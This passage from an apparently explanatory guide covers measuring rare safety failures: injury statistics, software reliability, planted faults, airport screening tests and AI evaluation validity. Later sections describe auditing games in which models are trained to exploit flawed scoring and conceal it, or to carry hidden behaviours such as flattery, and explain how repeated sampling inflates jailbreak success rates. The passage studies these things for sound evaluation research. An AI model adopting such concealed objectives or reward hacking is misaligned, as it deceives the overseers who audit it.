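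Reporting a TRIR to decimal places requires far more data. Hallowell and colleagues calculate that a company needs about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time employees for a year, to report a TRIR of 1.0 and mean "between 0.95 and 1.05". A second decimal place requires about 30 billion hours. These figures follow from the Poisson distribution. An interval of plus or minus 5% requires about 1,500 incidents, which take 300 million hours to occur at a rate of one per 200,000 hours.

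The paper's other findings are harder to trust. Hallowell and colleagues also analysed real records from ten construction organisations and reported that TRIR is 96–98% random, that it predicts future TRIR only with at least 100 months of data, and that it has no association with deaths. They give the total as 3.26 trillion worker-hours over 15 years (17 in the summary at the front). That would be almost 11 million full-time workers per firm, which can't be right. Billions would be plausible, but *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) repeats the figure of more than 3 trillion. An error in the total is a reason not to rely on the analysis, though it doesn't prove the analysis wrong. The case against decimal places and small comparisons doesn't depend on these data.

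### Do injuries predict deaths?

There is decent evidence from American mines against the claim that TRIR is unrelated to deaths. Whether the two are related matters more than how many decimal places TRIR is reported to, because many companies track minor injuries in the hope of preventing fatal ones.

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed more than 25,000 mines from 2000 to 2012 and found that mines with more of the less serious incidents in one year were more likely to have a death in the next. Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, repeated the analysis for 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. At least one death occurred in 413 of that study's mine-years.

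After adjusting for hours worked, each additional injury that led to lost working days raised the odds of a death the following year by 2%, each near miss by 3%, and each less serious reportable injury by 4%. Permanently disabling injuries had no statistically significant effect, though there were only about 1,000 of them. Hours worked predicted deaths better than any count of incidents.

These are weak signals. Ten additional reportable injuries would raise an average mine's chance of a year with at least one death from about 1 in 430 to about 1 in 290. The two studies use the same government database for overlapping years, so the second is not fully independent confirmation of the first. Larger mines have more injuries and more deaths, so mine size could explain part of the association if the adjustment for hours worked was imperfect. Yorio and colleagues say they studied prediction, not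 causation.

Their results also show why counts of reported events need careful interpretation. In the year after a death, a mine reported 67% more near misses. The mine may have become more dangerous, or its staff may have started reporting things they used to ignore.

Cooper, in *Take with a large pinch of salt*, reviews the evidence for and against an association and concludes that the question is open. As evidence against, he cites an Australian mining study in which deaths persisted while lost-time injuries fell. But the findings of Hallowell and colleagues and of Yorio and Moore may be easier to reconcile than they look. Hallowell and colleagues had monthly counts from ten organisations. Yorio and Moore mention in a footnote that their effects vanished at intervals shorter than a year, because so many of the months had no events. An association that takes yearly data from thousands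 of mines to detect could easily go undetected in ten firms' monthly figures. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell also point out that fatality rates are even less stable than TRIR, which weakens a finding of "no association".

Last year's injury counts may therefore help a regulator choose which of 25,000 mines to inspect, but a manager at one mine can't tell from a year with few injuries that deaths have become less likely.

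### Counting something more common

Oguz Erkal and Hallowell propose a replacement for TRIR that produces more data. An observer visits a work site, lists the hazards with enough energy to kill (more than 1,500 joules), such as suspended loads and power lines, and counts how many have a safeguard that works even if somebody makes a mistake. Training and warning signs don't qualify. In their example, a crew lifting a shelter over a pipe faced nine such hazards and had safeguards against five, for a score of 56%.

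One visit is a small sample, and 5 out of 9 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 21% to 86%. But a company can make thousands of these observations a year, while it may go years without a death. Relying on them requires the additional assumption that the safeguards on the list are the ones that prevent deaths.

The filter team's planted requests have the same advantage. Blocking 170 of 200 gives a rate of 85% with an interval of 79% to 89%, which is much narrower than any interval the team can get from 3 harmful answers.

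### Why testing cannot show a very low failure rate

More data helps, but two papers on software explain why a company cannot rely on testing alone to show that a system is safe enough when the required failure rate is very low.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) starts from a common requirement for airliners, that a critical system should have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying.

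They then ask what an observer can conclude after a system has run for some time without failing. For an observer who starts with no opinion about its reliability, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* after a clean period *t*₀ is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If an observer has no prior reason for confidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours, the observer needs to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. An observer with good reasons for confidence can start from a more favourable position. But Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who wants even odds of a million hours after testing for only a thousand must more or less believe in the million hours beforehand, so the test adds little.

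A company's record isn't enough to support the claim either. If a development method has succeeded all *n* times it was used, the same reasoning gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it will succeed next time, which is 86% after five successes.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate the expected wait for a single failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

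Fixing faults during testing does little to change this. Littlewood and Strigini analyse data from a command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.6 times as long. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and fixing each one helps less. Any fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct evidence that it hasn't is another long period without failures.

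Butler and Finelli describe an exception. Testing may be able to establish very low failure rates for a system that rarely receives inputs but can be tested quickly. If the system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days.

A computer can send a misuse filter millions of test requests in a day, but somebody has to judge whether each answer was harmful, and Butler and Finelli note that checking the answers often takes longer than running the system. The more serious obstacle is that tests must be statistically representative of real use, as Littlewood and Strigini stress. Three million test attacks without a failure would support a failure rate below one per million only for attacks like those in the test, and nobody can draw a random sample of the attacks that people will invent next quarter.

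A strict requirement can still be useful, but a claim of one failure in a billion has to rest mostly on other evidence, such as a simple design that differs little from one with a long record. That evidence usually supports only more modest claims.

### How to report a small number

A count should come with its exposure, since "no harmful answers found" could describe 2,000 conversations or 2 million. It should also come with an interval, or the 3/*n* bound if the count is zero. To keep the manager from mistaking a zero for good news, the filter team could report a single quarter's reviews like this: "We found no harmful answers in 2,000 randomly chosen conversations. The rate could be as high as 1,500 per million, or 15,000 in the quarter's traffic."

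It is also worth working out the smallest change that the indicator could detect, preferably before anyone sees the results. Take the team that expects 4 incidents a quarter, and say that it "detects" an improvement if the count is so low that chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. The last column gives the true reduction that the team would have an 80% chance of detecting:

| Period | Incidents expected with no change | Count needed | Smallest reduction it would probably detect |
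|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 4 | 0 | 94% |
| One year | 16 | 9 or fewer | 54% |
| Four years | 64 | 50 or fewer | 30% |

Even this is generous, because it treats the old average of 4 as known exactly. A quarterly chart of these incidents can't show a real 20% improvement, so the manager shouldn't use it to look for one. The planted requests are better at detecting change, though perhaps not as good as she would hope. With 200 new requests each quarter and a miss rate of 15%, the rate would have to fall to about 6% or rise to about 26% before the team would probably detect the change. Repeating the same requests makes the comparison more sensitive, but the result then applies only to those requests.

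An interval accounts only for chance. Cooper cites an estimate that employers fail to report about half of recordable incidents to the regulator, and an interval around the reported rate would not correct for the missing incidents. The filter team's reviewers can also miss harmful answers. If they recognise only half of the ones they read, the bound from 20,000 clean conversations rises from 150 to 300 per million, so the report should also state what share of harmful answers reviewers recognise.

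## Using planted faults to measure what checks miss

The reviewers' reports leave out the harmful answers they missed, so the team can't tell from the reports what share they recognise. To estimate that share, a tester can slip 40 harmful conversations into the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers flag 20, they recognise about half of conversations like those. A *planted fault* is a known fault or attack that somebody inserts to see whether a check finds it, and the share found is the check's *detection rate*.

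Software engineers have done this for decades under the name *error seeding*. According to *Software Quality*, Harlan Mills described the technique in an IBM report in 1972. One member of the test team inserts a known number of errors in a program, and the others find as many as they can. *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (McConnell, 1997) gives an invented example in which testers find 31 of 50 planted errors and 600 real ones. If they find real errors at the same rate, the program had 600 × 50/31, or about 967, real errors before testing, and about 367 remain.

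The first step is to build faults that resemble the real ones. McConnell recommends spreading them across all of the program's functions and all levels of severity. The second is to insert them before the check begins, without telling the checkers which they are. The third is to record which ones the checkers find and then remove every planted fault. McConnell warns that teams often forget to remove them, or introduce new errors when they do. If the filter team left a planted conversation in place, the security office could later find it and enter it in the register as a real attack. The last step is to use the detection rate to interpret the real findings.

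### From a detection rate to a total

The filter blocked 170 of 200 planted requests, a detection rate of 85% with an interval of 79% to 89%. Suppose the team goes through last quarter's 4,000 blocked replies and confirms that 17 of them came from real attacks. If *F* is the number of attacks found and *d* is the detection rate, the total number of attacks is roughly:

*N* = *F*/*d* = 17/0.85 = 20

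On this estimate, the filter stopped 17 attacks and let 3 through. The interval for the detection rate puts the total number of attacks between 19 and 22. Chance widens the range a little more, because a filter that catches exactly 85% of attacks could plausibly have caught 17 out of 24.

This estimate assumes that real attacks are as easy to catch as planted ones. If they are half as likely to be caught, the filter catches only 42.5% of them, so 17 catches would imply 40 attacks instead of 20, with 23 getting through instead of 3. That would contradict the team's claim that no more than 10 get through in a quarter. The security office found 3 harmful answers last quarter, which could be all of those that got through or about one in eight.

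More planted requests of the same kind wouldn't settle which estimate is right, because they would only narrow the interval for planted requests.

The team also needs to count false alarms, because a filter that blocked everything would catch all 200 planted requests. Testers can plant harmless requests too, such as chemistry homework questions, and record how many the filter blocks.

### Two reviewers and no plants

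*Capture-recapture* estimates a total without planting anything. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. For faults, the first reviewer's findings correspond to the marked fish.

Suppose two reviewers separately read the same conversations. The first finds 12 harmful answers, the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12, so she probably finds about half of all harmful answers, and her 10 imply a total of 20. In general, if the reviewers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ faults and have *m* in common:

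*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂/*m*

Together these two found 16 different harmful answers, so they probably missed about 4. The estimate is rough because the counts are so small. An overlap of 4 would have given a total of 30, and an overlap of 8 would have given 15.

McConnell requires the two groups to work independently and each to cover the whole program. If the reviewers split the conversations between them, their findings won't overlap and the formula can't be used. If they discuss what they find, the overlap grows and the estimate is too low.

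Shared blind spots also make the estimate too low, and they are harder to prevent. Suppose there are 40 harmful answers. Half are obvious, and each reviewer finds 80% of those. The other half are spread over several messages, and each reviewer finds 10% of those. On average, each reviewer finds 18, with 13 in common, and the formula gives an estimated total of 25. If neither reviewer could recognise the harmful answers spread over several messages, the formula would give 20, half the true number, and nothing in the data would look wrong.

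So the result is safer to read as a lower estimate, particularly when both reviewers had the same training. A security engineer and an automated search would probably miss fewer of the same faults than two colleagues who trained each other.

McConnell also applies capture-recapture to his invented program. Two groups of testers report 400 and 350 errors, with 150 in common, which gives an estimated total of 933. This is close to the 967 from error seeding, and he treats the agreement as a reason for more confidence. It does justify some confidence, but both estimates will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find and the planted ones are easy.

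### Fake bombs at airports

Real bombs are so rare in hand luggage that an airport can't judge its screeners by how many they find. Many airports use *threat image projection*, a system that adds stored X-ray pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether it was a projection.

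Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections from four years at a European airport. They compared screeners' projection scores with their results in covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to get real prohibited items through. Screeners found the item in 79% of 1,184 covert tests, a lower rate than for projections. But screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

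Projections at this airport were therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would find. Even the comparisons needed a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for scores that have consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 in the last six months of the study took 324 projections per screener, and 82% of the screeners had seen fewer.

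The requirement had roughly doubled since the start of the study because average scores had risen, which left less difference to measure. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

The US Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) covertly tests the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) by having investigators try to get simulated weapons or explosives past airport screeners. The inspector general, John Roth, said of tests at eight airports, "We found layers of security simply missing", according to The Washington Times (2015). DHS OIG (2017) found weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures at checkpoints, and DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) reported the same three kinds of weakness in the screening of checked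 bags.

The government classifies the detailed results, which keeps them from attackers but also prevents the public from judging whether screening is improving. Some older figures are public. Police Magazine (2007) reported that in covert tests, screeners missed fake bomb materials in 75% of 70 tests at Los Angeles in 2006, and in 60% of 75 tests at Chicago O'Hare. Both miss rates are much higher than the 21% at the European airport, but the items may have been much harder to find, so we can't use these figures to rank the airports.

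Measuring a weakness also does not fix it. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reported that Roth told Congress the 2015 results had not surprised the TSA, because its own covert tests had shown similar failures. *Aviation Security*, the public version of a classified report that GAO, Congress's audit office, issued in January 2019, concluded that the TSA had improved its covert testing but still needed to address the vulnerabilities.

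A projection tests only whether a screener notices a picture. A covert test can also check the scanner, the hand search and the procedures, but it costs far more, and Buser and colleagues had about 1,000 projections for every covert test. The filter team could also combine the two approaches, keeping its 200 planted requests and paying outsiders to attempt a smaller number of attacks as ordinary customers, through any of the company's products they choose. If one of them used the phone app, the team might discover that the app bypasses the filter.

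The outsiders' results would also help in choosing between the estimates of 20 and 40 attacks. If the filter stopped 26 of their 40 attempts (65%), the 17 real catches would imply about 26 attacks, with a range of 22 to 34. That range is wider than the one from the planted requests, but it depends on a more believable assumption.

### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Software is a good place to test this because developers eventually find many of the real bugs and record how they fixed them. Much of the research concerns *mutation testing*, in which a tool makes small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus with a minus or deleting a statement. Each change is a planted fault, called a *mutant*, and running the program's existing tests shows whether they detect it.

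*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) studied this method at Google, where a tool had produced almost 15 million mutants over six years. The researchers examined the code as it was before developers fixed each of 1,502 high-priority bugs. For 70% of the bugs, they could generate a mutant that the existing tests missed but that the test written for the real bug would have caught. A developer who saw that mutant and wrote a test for it might have prevented the bug. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) had found a similar link for 73% of 357 real faults in five open-source programs.

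The other 30% or so matter more to a team that relies on planted faults. Just and colleagues judged that better mutants could represent 10% of their real faults, but that no mutant could represent the remaining 17%. Petrović and colleagues examined 50 of the bugs without a matching mutant and found no obvious way to create one for 23 of them. These included subtle configuration changes and errors in the specification. Mutation testing can check whether programmers implemented an algorithm correctly, but it cannot show that they chose the wrong one.

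These percentages show only that looking for mutants would often lead a developer to the right place, not that real bugs are as easy to find as mutants. That is enough for Google, which shows undetected mutants to developers as suggestions for new tests. It doesn't calculate a score, so nobody has to assume that catching 85% of mutants means catching 85% of bugs.

Results for *fuzzers*, programs that search for bugs by feeding another program huge numbers of altered inputs, are much less encouraging. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 years of total computing time. Together, the fuzzers found 828 of the 978 bugs (85%) planted in 16 test programs from a bug-finding competition. Those programs also contained 50 real, publicly reported bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them.

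Bundt and colleagues think the difference is largely due to where the bugs are. Tools that plant bugs tend to put them in or near code that runs on ordinary inputs, because the tool can confirm that an input will trigger a bug there. Many real bugs are in code that rarely runs. A team that used the 85% to estimate the number of real bugs would have found none and wrongly concluded that the code had no bugs.

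The bias can also go the other way. Andrews (2005) found that mutants were similar to real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. This could easily happen to the filter team if its testers write ingenious attacks and most real attackers put in little effort. If the filter catches 95% of real attacks, its 17 catches imply only about 18 attacks.

Real items were somewhat harder to find than planted ones at the European airport and far harder in the fuzzing experiments, while Andrews found a case where they seemed easier. There is no standard correction, so each team has to measure the difference for its own check. Besides hiring outsiders, the filter team could collect real attacks that came to light in some other way, such as through a police investigation or a warning from another company, and test whether the filter blocks them.

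### How checkers learn to recognise the plants

Even a good set of planted faults can get easier to spot with time, and some faults are easy to spot from the start. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images. They judged that 24% contained visible errors, such as a bomb that passed through the solid heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to everything around it. They rated 26% as showing an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found at least one of these problems in 34% of the images. The share was 65% when the system projected the item onto loose things in a tray and 8% when it projected the item onto a bag.

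A screener could use these errors to find the projections without getting any better at finding bombs. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the same images to 83 other screeners to see how much the errors helped. Items at odd angles were easier to find, but items that passed through other objects were not. They estimated that without the odd angles, screeners at that airport would miss 12.8% of projections instead of 11.7%. The effect is small, so these errors are probably not the main reason why screeners score higher on projections than in covert tests.

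Familiarity with the planted faults could be a larger problem. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had two libraries of about 1,000 images, with four views of each item, and replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Detection rates rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to know the images. Any team that reuses its planted faults will have the same difficulty, because the score rises in both cases.

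Checkers can also learn that anything alarming is probably a test. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who meets threats only as projections may relax once the system shows that no projection is present, and assume that the bag is safe when the item could be real. They recommend frequent covert tests so that screeners keep expecting real items.

Automated checks can also detect planted faults by their artificial features. Many of the planted bugs in the fuzzing experiments were triggered only by a particular number that appeared in the program's code. When Bundt and colleagues gave one fuzzer a list of the numbers in the code, it found 655 of 861 planted bugs, compared with 15 without the list. The list helped with this artificial kind of bug, so a buyer who compared fuzzers on this test might choose one that was no better at finding real bugs.

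The filter team's reviewers might notice that planted conversations all come from new accounts or share one tester's phrasing. The team can check by asking reviewers to mark which of the harmful conversations they flagged look planted. If the reviewers are usually right, their detection rate probably overstates how well they would catch real ones. It should help to write the planted conversations by reworking past real attacks, to vary who writes them, and to keep them secret from the reviewers.

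### Hidden objectives in AI models

Researchers now plant faults in AI models to test the people and programs that inspect them. In an *auditing game*, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and other groups try to discover it. For a well-known game described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high training scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective.

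This was valuable evidence that such an audit can succeed. But 3 successes out of 4 give a very imprecise detection rate, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model, so we learn little about how they would do with a different objective. The game is also hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't play again.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with an AI agent in place of the human teams. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company where several of the paper's authors work. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model at length, then submits ten guesses and succeeds if any is right. Sheshadri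 and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool they were comparing.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. Adding the best tool, which generates many varied text openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Another tool, which supplied summaries of conversations from an existing auditing program, lowered the overall success rate to 30.9%. With these summaries, the agent found one behaviour, giving in to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but it found another, excessive concern for animal welfare, in 37 runs instead of 60. Without planted behaviours to test against, people might have assumed that more information could only help.

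The agent's success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers planted a behaviour. They taught it to some models through documents that described it and to others through example conversations, and they used two kinds of training to stop models from admitting to it. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest combination of these methods and 22.2% on the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about 2 percentage points.

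Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which combination most resembles a future model with a real fault. They suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge during normal training, because the extra training that plants a behaviour changes only a small part of the model. A more capable agent might do better than theirs, but their agent knew that every model had something to find, which an auditor of a new model would not know. The set included no clean models, so the success rates also don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag one.

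These rates matter most when a real audit finds nothing. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a hidden behaviour of this kind, and auditors investigate every suspicion without confirming any. The chance then falls to about 4.5% if such audits catch 58% of hidden behaviours, but only to 8% if they catch 22%.

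## Checking whether an AI safety metric measures safety

The *validity* of an indicator is the degree to which it measures what people take it to measure. A score can be precise and still have nothing to do with safety. For example, a company could measure the average length of its model's refusals to the nearest word and learn nothing about misuse.

Psychologists have worked for decades on how to check that a test measures what it is meant to measure, because they test for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They call this property *construct validity*, a term that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. AI developers have the same problem with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues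 had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and some of that evidence was slight, such as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were open to dispute.

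The review covered only papers from leading conferences, so it may not describe the tests that companies build for themselves. Pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. Even so, a team that picks up a published safety benchmark can't assume anybody has checked it. Four checks are worth running before the team adopts any metric.

### Does it move when safety changes?

One way to check whether a metric measures safety is to change how safe the system is on purpose and see whether the score changes too. The filter team could take an offline copy of its filter, disable the part that reads earlier messages in a conversation, and run the 200 planted requests again. If every planted request fits in a single message, the score will still be about 85% even though the copy is plainly worse, which shows that the score can't detect this kind of damage. This uses the planted-fault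 method to test the metric, with the fault planted in the filter. It helps to damage the copy in stages, because a score that falls only when the filter has nearly stopped working gives no early warning.

The score should also stay about the same when nothing relevant has changed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, warns that small changes in a prompt's wording can change scores a lot. The team can test this by rewording all 200 requests without changing what they ask for. If the same filter scores 85% on one wording and 72% on the other, a five-point rise next quarter could easily come from the wording. Using several phrasings of each request averages out some of this variation.

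The Frontier Model Forum also recommends testing both the whole system and the underlying model, because safeguards change what users receive. A benchmark score for the model alone cannot be used to judge the filter, because the score would stay the same if the filter team switched the filter off.

### Does it stay still when only capability changes?

Many safety scores rise because AI companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many. The title is their word for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

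The researchers first measured how capable each model was with a single number. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths, common sense and medicine, and put them on the same scale. They then used *principal component analysis* to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. Each model's weighted sum was its capabilities score, which captured 71% of the variation in the benchmark results.

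Next they tested the models on safety benchmarks, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. For each benchmark they calculated a Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. This compares two rankings, and runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the opposite order). A selection of the results:

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
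|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its restrictions | −0.31 |
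| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlated with capability at 0.8 was no more distinct from capability than those benchmarks were from each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability.

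A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability may still measure a safety property, because more capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions. Ren and colleagues accept this, and advise safety researchers to work on problems that won't shrink as models become more capable. A manager may be able to use such a score to judge whether the product is getting safer, but not whether her team's work is helping, because the score would have risen without the team.

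Strong negative correlations with capability need the same care. Ren and colleagues consider tests of dangerous knowledge less open to safetywashing because more capable models do worse on them, but a correlation of −0.86 is as strong as one of 0.86, and a company could improve its score by releasing a weaker model. A correlation near zero doesn't show that a metric is good, since random scores would also have one. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.4, their cut-off for "low", is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7.

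Sometimes a different formula solves the problem. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores better because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across chat models, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

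The filter team can run a more direct check by keeping the filter the same and changing the model behind it. Suppose the new model refuses more of the planted requests by itself, leaving the filter nothing to block in those cases. If the testers count these refusals as blocks, the score might rise from 85% to 92% even though the filter hasn't changed. The testers could avoid this by scoring only the requests that the model answered.

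### Does it agree with a different measurement?

Two measurements of the same property should agree, and they should preferably work in different ways. In 1959, Donald Campbell, of Campbell's law, and Donald Fiske proposed checking for this agreement by measuring several traits, each by several methods. Measurements of one trait by different methods should then agree more closely than measurements of different traits by the same method.

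Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this to AI in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Capability benchmarks mostly ranked the models in similar orders, but safety benchmarks with the same label often didn't. Correlations between pairs labelled "refusal", "bias" or "safety detection" were frequently near zero or negative, so a model could do well on one bias benchmark and badly on another.

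A benchmark's scoring method often affected its results more than its subject did. Benchmarks that used another language model as the judge tended to rank models similarly even when they tested different things. Gender bias and racial bias scores from the same benchmark also agreed more closely than gender bias scores from two different benchmarks.

Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, may measure something other than bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't reveal this. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. They didn't separate reasoning from general ability, so the correlation with reasoning may partly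 reflect general ability. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind for using part of BBQ as a safety metric, after finding that scores on that part had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. Two years later, according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in commercial model releases.

Well-made benchmarks can still agree only weakly with each other. Desai and colleagues point out that a concept like bias may have several parts that don't rise and fall together. In that case each part needs its own score and name. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* suggests that combining many separate measurements of an ability can improve the estimate even if each has problems. This works when the problems are independent, but averaging won't remove an error that comes from a shared judge or format.

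The filter team could test its last four filter versions with both the planted requests and the paid outsiders, then compare how the two methods rank them. If the rankings were unrelated, they would match only one time in 24. The percentages don't have to match, since the outsiders' attacks may be harder. With only 40 attempts per version, though, versions of similar quality could swap places by chance.

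### How the number of attempts changes an attack success rate

The most common score for safeguards against misuse is the *attack success rate*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it is usually the share of harmful requests for which an attack worked, not, as the name suggests, the share of attacks that worked. They also explain that researchers differ in how many attempts they allow.

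Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one. For the new method, they generated 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to choose the most promising one. For the older method, they generated only one response. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 attempts will work. The comparison therefore can't show which method is better.

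The filter team's own figures could shift in the same way. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the filter may stop a request once and let the same request through the next time. The planted requests have a miss rate of 15% with one attempt each. With more attempts, the share that gets through at least once depends on how the misses are spread:

| How the misses are spread over the 200 requests | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
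|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 always get through and 170 never do | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 20 always get through, 100 have a 10% chance each time, 80 never do | 15% | 30% | 43% | 60% |
| All 200 have a 15% chance each time | 15% | 56% | 80% | over 99% |

Converting a one-attempt rate into a ten-attempt rate requires knowing each request's chance of success. In experiments with two Llama 2 models, Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the randomness of the responses left the one-attempt rate at around 20% over most of the range. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts increased, because more requests now had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

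The right number of attempts depends on the attacker. If the company suspends an account after five blocked requests, the five-attempt rate is a sensible choice, though a determined attacker will open more accounts.

Repeating a request is a stronger attack than it looks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak and sampled 50 responses to each with very high randomness. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study reported 31% for the same requests with one attempt, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of a jailbreak's success may come from the number of attempts.

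Two exercises with the same number of attempts can still differ in the requests they use. Some of those 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were clearly acceptable. A model that complies with the acceptable requests gets a worse score but is no less safe.

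The judge's errors can also favour one system over another. In an example from the paper, two systems each give harmful answers to half of the requests, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system it flags 90% of the harmful answers and 30% of the harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second it flags 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system.

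Red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, is still useful because even one working attack gives the team something to fix, whatever the attack success rate. But if one contractor reported a rate of 35% last year and another reports 20% this year, the manager can't conclude that the filter improved unless the requests, attempts, attackers' resources and judging were comparable.

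### Could it have come out badly?

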